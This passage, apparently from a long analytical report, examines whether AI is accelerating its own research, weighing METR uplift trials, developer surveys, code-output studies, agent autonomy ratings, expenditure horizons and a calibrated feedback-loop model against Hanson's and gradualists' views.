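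The same reasoning is a problem for Hanson. A one-year lead is worth about 5 per cent in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but a factor of 4,096 (12 doublings) in one that doubles every month. A lead that Hanson considered harmless could therefore be enormous in the fast mode he predicted. His best defence is that the transition starts slowly. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected output to take about three years to reach annual doubling. The first project would have its lead while emulations were still expensive and growth was modest, and rivals could catch up before growth reached full speed.

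The need for physical production would also slow a project that tried to do everything itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth in physical production would start later and more slowly than the acceleration in AI research. At first, AI would direct human workers. Robot factories and later nanotechnology would replace them, and the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. If this order is right, even a laboratory whose AI was rapidly improving its own software would need many outside workers and suppliers before it became self-sufficient.

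### Developers that improve one another

The 2008 debate treated sharing mainly as something that keeps a leader from getting too far ahead. In his 2026 paper, Burtsev shows that it can also speed up the whole field. An AI developer learns from its competitors, and what it does with their ideas can help them in turn, so a gain may return to the company that made it after passing through several others.

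As a simplified example, suppose there are three developers, and each gain in research ability at one company leads, one development cycle later, to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company. Working alone, a company that starts with a gain of 1 gets 0.7 after one cycle, 0.49 after two and about 0.03 after ten. Now suppose that each gain also produces a gain 0.2 times as large at each of the other two companies. The total for the field is then 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 after one cycle, 1.21 after two and about 2.6 after ten, so the three companies together can sustain a process that none of them could sustain alone.

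Burtsev's version is more general. He arranges the effects in a matrix K, whose entry K_ij measures how much a gain at developer j helps developer i, relative to how quickly i's research is getting harder. Gains amplify when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1. The logic resembles Davidson and colleagues' network of research sectors, with companies in place of technologies.

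Burtsev also simulates how long AI would take to get from roughly human-level research ability to something far beyond it. It takes 6.1 years with three secretive laboratories, the leading one just at the threshold on its own. It takes 2.8 years with three open developers, all below the threshold, even though they put in a fifth less research effort. All these numbers are illustrative, so they show only that sharing could matter this much.

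Nobody has measured how much AI developers help one another. The benefit may be small, because a discovery helps a competitor only if the competitor has not already made it. Companies might also spend less on research if others could copy the results.

If sharing does have a strong effect, the loop is stronger across the whole field than within a single company. Someone who studied only one company could find that its gains fade and wrongly conclude that AI research can't sustain its own acceleration, even though the field as a whole can. The leaks that Hanson expected to hold back a lone winner would then help cause the acceleration. This version of recursive self-improvement is the closest to his view of growth, since it is both explosive and shared.

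### Signs in the economic statistics

By late 2026, official output and productivity figures showed nothing like a new growth mode. World output was still on course to take decades to double, not years or months. This rules out a transition that is already well under way, but not one that has just begun. In Hanson's example of a future transition, the first noticeable change raises growth by only 6 per cent of its usual rate, say from 4 per cent a year to about 4.2, which is smaller than ordinary fluctuations.

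Hanson also expected a new mode to exist on a small scale long before it affected total growth. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1 per cent of world output and triples every year. It adds about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.7 in the third. The effect on productivity would be just as small at first. For a year or two, the statistics would look much the same whether the industry was the start of a new mode or was about to slow down, as nearly every fast-growing industry before it had done.

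## How much AI speeds up its developers' staff

If AI is speeding up AI research, AI companies should see the effect long before it appears in economic statistics. They usually look for uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the output or speed of the people who use them. A programmer who uses AI to finish a three-hour job in two hours has an uplift of 1.5 on that job.

Reports of uplift often mix up four quantities: how fast people finish a task, how much code they produce, how much research they get done, and how fast the company's models improve. Suppose researchers spend 30 per cent of their time on coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 77.5 (70 hours of other work and 7.5 of coding), so the research as a whole goes about 1.29 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.43. Model progress speeds up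 even less, because it also depends on computing power. If thinking has a weight of one-third in research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, 1.29 times as much of it speeds up progress by only about 9 per cent, even though the company could truthfully report a fourfold speed-up in coding.

The example assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the work 1.25 times as fast, the research would go about 1.6 times as fast. A small speedup in the rest of the work therefore matters about as much as a huge speedup in coding.

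### METR's randomised trials

The most reliable way to measure how AI affects people's speed on a task is to randomize when they may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this with 16 programmers in a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Each programmer listed real tasks from a large open-source project, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the 246 tasks took about two hours each. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models.

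The programmers' tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

The slowdown result is now dated, because the trial used models from early 2025. Fewer than half of the programmers had tried Cursor before. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, so people who knew them well had less to gain from help. Even in 2025, the trial may have missed some of the tasks where AI was most useful. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The gap between what the programmers believed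 and what happened matters more today, because most later figures for uplift are self-reported.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the original programmers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

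METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

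A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the programmer submits only the first nine, the trial finds no effect. Over all ten tasks, AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to 20, an uplift of 1.9. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports an attempt to allow for this selection, which gave an estimated speed-up of about 20 per cent. The assumptions were deliberately chosen to lean towards high values, and the estimate still relies on guesses about work that METR never observed.

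But the programmer might never have started the 20-hour task without AI. In that case, AI has added one finished task, which may be worth much less than 18 hours of the programmer's time.

### What staff report

METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics, about how much faster AI made their work and how much it increased the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

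METR gives an example of how the two can differ. A researcher spends 90 per cent of the week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other 10 per cent on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks. The researcher can therefore claim a speed-up of 3.9, although the ordinary work went no faster and the website may matter very little.

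Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may have had unusual experiences or strong opinions.

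The respondents thought uplift was rising. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 for March 2027. By these medians, uplift grew about 54 per cent in the first year, and respondents expected it to grow only 25 per cent in the second.

Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude extra websites, but METR suspects that people answering such surveys think about the tasks they actually did with AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues call fourfold "very likely to be an overestimate".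 Many of the staff had not worked without AI for a year or more, and people in METR's first trial misjudged how AI had affected work they had just done.

Anthropic also doubts that its research as a whole sped up nearly as much. In the model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two. One reason it gave is that promising ideas need to be tested at large scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one its staff reported.

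Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this estimate. By its author's understanding of another group's forecasting model, making the staff's work about eight times as fast would be enough to double progress. The post also criticizes the survey for mostly capturing "vibes" and not corresponding to any clear definition of uplift. If progress rises as a constant power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, while the other model implies about 1.6 times. These figures are fairly close, but starting from a true fourfold uplift, the other model needs only one more doubling of uplift to reach twice the pace of progress without uplift, while Anthropic's estimate requires more than three.

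Anthropic also had some evidence from research output. In the first weeks after staff got access to Mythos Preview, several people claimed that it had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different from what they had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

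The pace of improvement in the models doesn't settle how much AI speeds up staff either. Anthropic tracks that pace with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, its models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. A strong feedback loop would cause this kind of acceleration, but Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made them without much help from AI. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check much of this.

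### More code and fewer releases

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a similar share of AI-written code for his company in April.

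Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The errors became a thousand times rarer, which is useful, but the company had not planned to have an engineer spend four years on them.

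Studies of other companies give a better idea of what such counts mean. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to review) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when the monthly average per active programmer was 44.3, up from 21.2, a factor of 2.09.

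Other things changed at the company in those months, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of programmers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate was an uplift of 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave about 14 and 18 per cent, though the 18 per cent figure could easily be due to chance. He and colleagues think these two methods miss part of an effect that grows as people keep using the tools. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

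The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. The smaller gain there fits METR's first trial, which covered old, large projects. Spending per programmer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per programmer rose only 1.7-fold.

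Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share with a human reviewer fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards. This is some evidence that quality didn't fall, but it wouldn't reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

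*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the extra code through to finished software. The researchers studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar programmer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

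| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in lines of code therefore came with only 30 per cent more releases. An eightfold increase at Anthropic could also be consistent with a modest gain in finished work. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. If the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited AI output would raise the output of the next stage by only 26 per cent.

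They also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Either the extra apps were poor, or people needed more time to find them. AI laboratories have different bottlenecks from software companies, however, because they need computing power to run experiments but don't need to find customers for them.

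The evidence from AI development itself is thinner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and finds traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period studied. That is a minimum, because people can use AI without leaving a trace. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that involved AI than of the others, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused most of it.

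### Coding agents and compilers

So far these results support much of what gradualists claim. Compilers write all of a programmer's machine code, so a machine that writes 80 per cent of a company's code is less new than it sounds. Programmers who got compilers spent their time on other parts of the job, which then limited how much they could do, and coding agents have had a similar effect. He and his colleagues compare the agents with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff. At the company they studied, adopting AI brought an immediate gain of about 12 per cent, and most of the rest of the gain came gradually as people used the tools more.

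AI differs from compilers in two ways, though. First, it can also take over the work that its own output creates. Compilers helped people produce more programs but not review them, whereas the same kinds of model that write code can check it. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers were covering more pull requests than human reviewers soon after the company set its goal. If this continues at later stages, today's bottlenecks will be a poor guide to how much AI can speed up research. It is still uncertain whether the reviews are good enough. Anthropic found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, which is useful but would still have missed most of them.

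The second difference is how quickly new generations of tools have arrived. In Demirer and colleagues' data, from 2022 to 2026, autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent, and agents that work alongside a programmer raised them by a further 20 per cent. A single gain of 10 or 20 per cent is ordinary for a new tool, and in Jones's model it would speed up progress only temporarily. Several such gains in a few years, each larger than the last, would be unusual. But two generations are too few to establish a trend, and the data don't cover models released later in 2026.

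The gains researchers have measured in finished work are therefore still within the range of a very good conventional tool, and the much larger figures come from surveys or from counting code. The gradualist's comparison would fail if new models kept adding gains at least this large to the whole of research, including choosing experiments and checking results. Uplift studies could show only part of such a change, because they measure what people do with AI's help and leave out research that AI agents do on their own.

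## How much AI research AI does by itself

A firm that buys better tools for its engineers still relies on the engineers. An AI agent that plans an experiment, runs it and acts on the result is doing an engineer's job, so the comparison with earlier toolmakers gets weaker as AI developers hand whole pieces of research to agents. Most of what outsiders know about how much research agents do by themselves comes from the developers' own figures, although METR and Epoch AI have made some independent checks.

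### From assistance to autonomy

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that go into frontier AI, from deciding what to work on to reporting results. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of the task current AI can do.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | everything |
| 1 | occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | the work itself, much as before |
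| 2 | speeds up parts of the task | drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 | large chunks, under close direction | make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4 | most of the task, from a high-level request | supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | the whole task | little or nothing |

The ratings are subjective, and the level depends on how narrowly one defines the task. A compiler would score 5 for translating a program into machine code, but it is not an autonomous researcher. AI stops being comparable to a tool only when it works at or near level 5 on almost all of the tasks, including choosing what to study. Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on human work would not cover.

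Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do automatable research, because companies are slow to reorganise or regulators require it. A company would also have little reason to replace its existing staff with AI that costs the same, though it could expand faster by adding agents than by hiring.

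Security concerns can also limit how much research an AI does. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. A company could hold back an AI that is good at AI research for the same reason.

### Problems with a score

Developers have had the most success on problems where a program can check the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a piece of code, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of Google's own figures. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23 per cent speed-up in an important Gemini training kernel, a small program for a calculation that chips repeat constantly. It also found a better rule for scheduling computing jobs, which recovered 0.7 per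 cent of Google's computing power worldwide.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helps to train Gemini, so this is a feedback loop. But a faster kernel speeds up only part of training. If the kernel took up 5 per cent of training time, for example, running it 1.23 times as fast would shorten training by about 0.9 per cent.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a test that it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

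Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training runs, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same task. The comparison with people covers at most a working day, and Anthropic gives no figure for what someone could achieve in a month.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents designed their own research into whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

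The agents got much further than the two researchers, though they also put in ten times as many hours, assuming the researchers worked 40 hours each. The agents proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests and shared their findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

### Choosing the next step

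Research often has no score to aim at, so someone has to decide which experiment is worth running. Anthropic tried to measure this judgement using records of its researchers' work with Claude from early 2026. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

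Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so winning most of them doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent. If the win rates from the two sets held for all research decisions, Mythos Preview would win more than half of them only if researchers could have done better at more than about two-thirds of them. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that the models' judgement is improving, although it relies on one Claude model to judge the others.

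In September 2026 Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate its research and development as a whole. It rated Claude at level 4, where AI "leads", for 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

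The rise may look more sudden than the improvement behind it. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them past it by August. The index also measures a share of the work, not a share of the progress. If the work that Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, that change alone would make research about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people still spend time supervising that work, so the speedup would be smaller.

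OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar claim. It announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning an AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher days. OpenAI did the measuring itself, using an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

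Even by these measurements, over half of the intern's successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it would still work under human supervision.

AI that needs human help takes up people's time and also spends time waiting for them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. With enough computing power, the same agents could do five times as much in a session if they never had to wait, even if they were no more intelligent. The work of setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew, from 10 per cent of interactive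 sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Better AI had therefore not yet reduced the need for human attention, and a developer could work much faster once it did.

### Checks from outside

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the sample size and framing of a survey about how people used the model. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

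Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined information about Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, to allow for more uncertainty. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of this share.

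METR found that researchers at Anthropic used the models mainly as assistants. Progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these might soon become more important. This finding is compatible with the 26 per cent in Anthropic's index, because people supervise that work too. If METR's estimate is right, a developer can nearly double its pace with AI that still needs people, the possibility METR had raised in May.

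The estimate is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The index behind the 1.9 covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

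In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those in laboratories that do, but the result is a reason not to infer autonomy from benchmark scores.

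### How far an agent's money goes

A fair comparison between people and agents has to include what each costs, including the computing power for experiments. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person makes more on larger ones.

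METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contestants had already reduced the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction took around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents try to improve the March 2026 code on their own.

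METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000 after spending more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at $2,500 for each 1 per cent, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.2 per cent, or one second of training time. On code that dozens of people have already worked hard to speed up, agents achieve far less than Anthropic's 52-fold result would suggest.

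These horizons are rough estimates. METR's agents ran many experiments, probably inefficiently, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents cheaper to run but probably wouldn't raise the largest speed-up they reached. It also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest. The Decoder points out that the study leaves out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better. METR tested only agents working alone, so its results don't show how much the agents could help a person.

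### Low and high apples

A laboratory can't get around an expenditure horizon by running the same agent many times on small budgets. Cunningham and Shetty explain why with a model of a person and a robot picking apples, which represent possible improvements to an algorithm. The person can reach the whole tree, while the robot is cheaper but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

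λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach. The amounts spent on the person and the robot are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining apples they can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 30 of them. Every $1,000 spent on the robot halves the number left within its reach, while every $10,000 spent on the person halves the number left on the whole tree. The table shows how many apples each would pick alone.

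| Money spent | Apples picked by the person | Apples picked by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7 | 15 |
| $2,000 | 13 | 23 |
| $5,000 | 29 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 75 | 30 |

The robot's expenditure horizon is about $5,000. A second identical robot would find almost nothing, because the first has cleared the branches they can both reach. The owner should switch to the person after about $1,950, when an extra dollar buys the same number of apples from either of them. From then on, the person picks the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. The robot has given the owner a head start worth about $1,700 but has not made later progress any faster.

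In most models of self-improvement, AI makes human researchers more productive or acts as additional researchers, and either effect raises the rate of progress for as long as the AI is in use. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, each generation of AI produces a burst of improvements and then stalls until a new generation can make harder ones.

Several results from early 2026 are consistent with the argument. Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. He called the gains real but not ground-breaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, mostly by applying standard programming techniques. By comparison, Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's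 parameters during training, had cut it by 21 per cent.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. They describe these estimates as loose readings of the evidence, and METR's later measurements were lower. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of work.

In reply to the claim that agents find only shallow improvements, Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this. METR (2026) graded the speedrun's 77 records by how unobvious the ideas were and used Muon as an example of a breakthrough, but Muon accounts for only about 7 per cent of the 31-fold speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

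That share doesn't include the later improvements that a breakthrough makes possible. When people find a new design, agents may then be able to find many small improvements to it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this effect but leave it out of the basic model. If it is strong, agents could keep contributing for as long as people keep making discoveries, but the loop would still depend on people.

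### Single jumps and a lasting loop

The apple-picking model allows self-sustaining acceleration, because the improvements that agents find can help build the next generation of agents. Cunningham and Shetty's condition is that, without human help, each generation contributes a larger improvement to the next generation than it received from the last. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of each new model.

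If each generation adds a smaller percentage improvement than the last, the loop fades, as in Chalmers's example. But agents stall within each generation whether the loop is fading or accelerating, so a stall after a new release isn't evidence that the loop is weak.

The overall rate of progress can't easily distinguish these cases either. Developers release new models so often that separate jumps would blend into a smooth curve, and people are making discoveries at the same time. A better test would give several generations of agents the same budget and starting code, with no human help. If each model's gains level off as its budget grows, agents are still running out of improvements they can find. Comparing the generations would then show whether newer agents can find more improvements, and how many more.

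If an AI's gains from more spending no longer levelled off sooner than a person's, the person would not catch up at any budget, so there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, that research would be automated under many definitions.

The growth from 3-fold to 52-fold on Anthropic's training-code task and the better results of newer models in the speedrun show that agents have become more capable at AI research. But people did much of the work of building those newer models, and they used more computing power than before. To show a lasting loop of self-improvement, researchers would also have to find out how much of each new model's added ability came from improvements that earlier agents made.

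## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration

Nobody has published a record of how much of each new model's ability came from the work of earlier models. Economists can still estimate the strength of the feedback loop by measuring each of its steps and multiplying the results. Cunningham and colleagues did this in September 2026 and found the loop too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Two months later, METR's study of Anthropic gave some reasons to think the loop was getting stronger.

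### Once round the loop

To estimate the loop between better methods and more capable AI, Cunningham and colleagues add a step in between. More capable AI raises a company's research effort, and more research effort produces better methods. The strength of the loop is then a product:

strength = r · ε_RC · ε_CA

As before, r is the returns to research. ε_CA is the elasticity of capability C to algorithmic efficiency A, and ε_RC is the elasticity of research effort R to capability. A strength of 0.6 means that a 1 per cent improvement in methods eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent improvement. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a strength of 1.

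The formula follows from Jones's equation. The direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones, 1−β, plus the effect that runs through AI, λ · ε_RC · ε_CA, must exceed 1. Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives r · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1, since r = λ/β.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the leading companies' staff and computing power, so r is about 1.

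They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating each extra point as the same proportional gain in capability. Across past models, doubling training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points, which makes the elasticity of capability with respect to compute about 6.5. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect, so ε_CA is also about 6.5.

The loop therefore reaches the threshold if ε_RC is at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

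At that rate, research productivity doubles about every 4.5 points. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that a five-point gain roughly doubles the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. So a model that can handle tasks twice as long would have to make research slightly more than twice as productive.

To see whether this has been happening, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Uplift therefore grew by about 9 per cent per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. To reach the threshold, it would have had to grow almost twelvefold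 over those 16 points.

### How much the inputs could change the answer

Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The table shows how the feedback strength, calculated from the formula, changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the calibration | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
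| None | 0.56 |
| The true uplift is twofold | 0.28 |
| The fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| Better methods raise capability half as much as assumed | 0.28 |

The effect of capability on research is the least certain input. Staff probably overestimate their uplift, and their work is only part of what research needs, so the true strength may be well below 0.56. But the estimate averages over 16 points, so it would not show a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the uplift came from the latest models, the loop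 may already have been near the threshold.

Estimates of efficiency growth also differ enough to change the result. Anson Ho's tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, including the stages after the main training, while the 2.5-fold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues covers only the main training at the largest scale. Gundlach and colleagues also found that many improvements work only in large training runs. This casts doubt on the 6.5, because with a fixed supply of chips, better methods might raise capability less than extra computing power once did. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since companies began running coding agents in large numbers, which would lower r.

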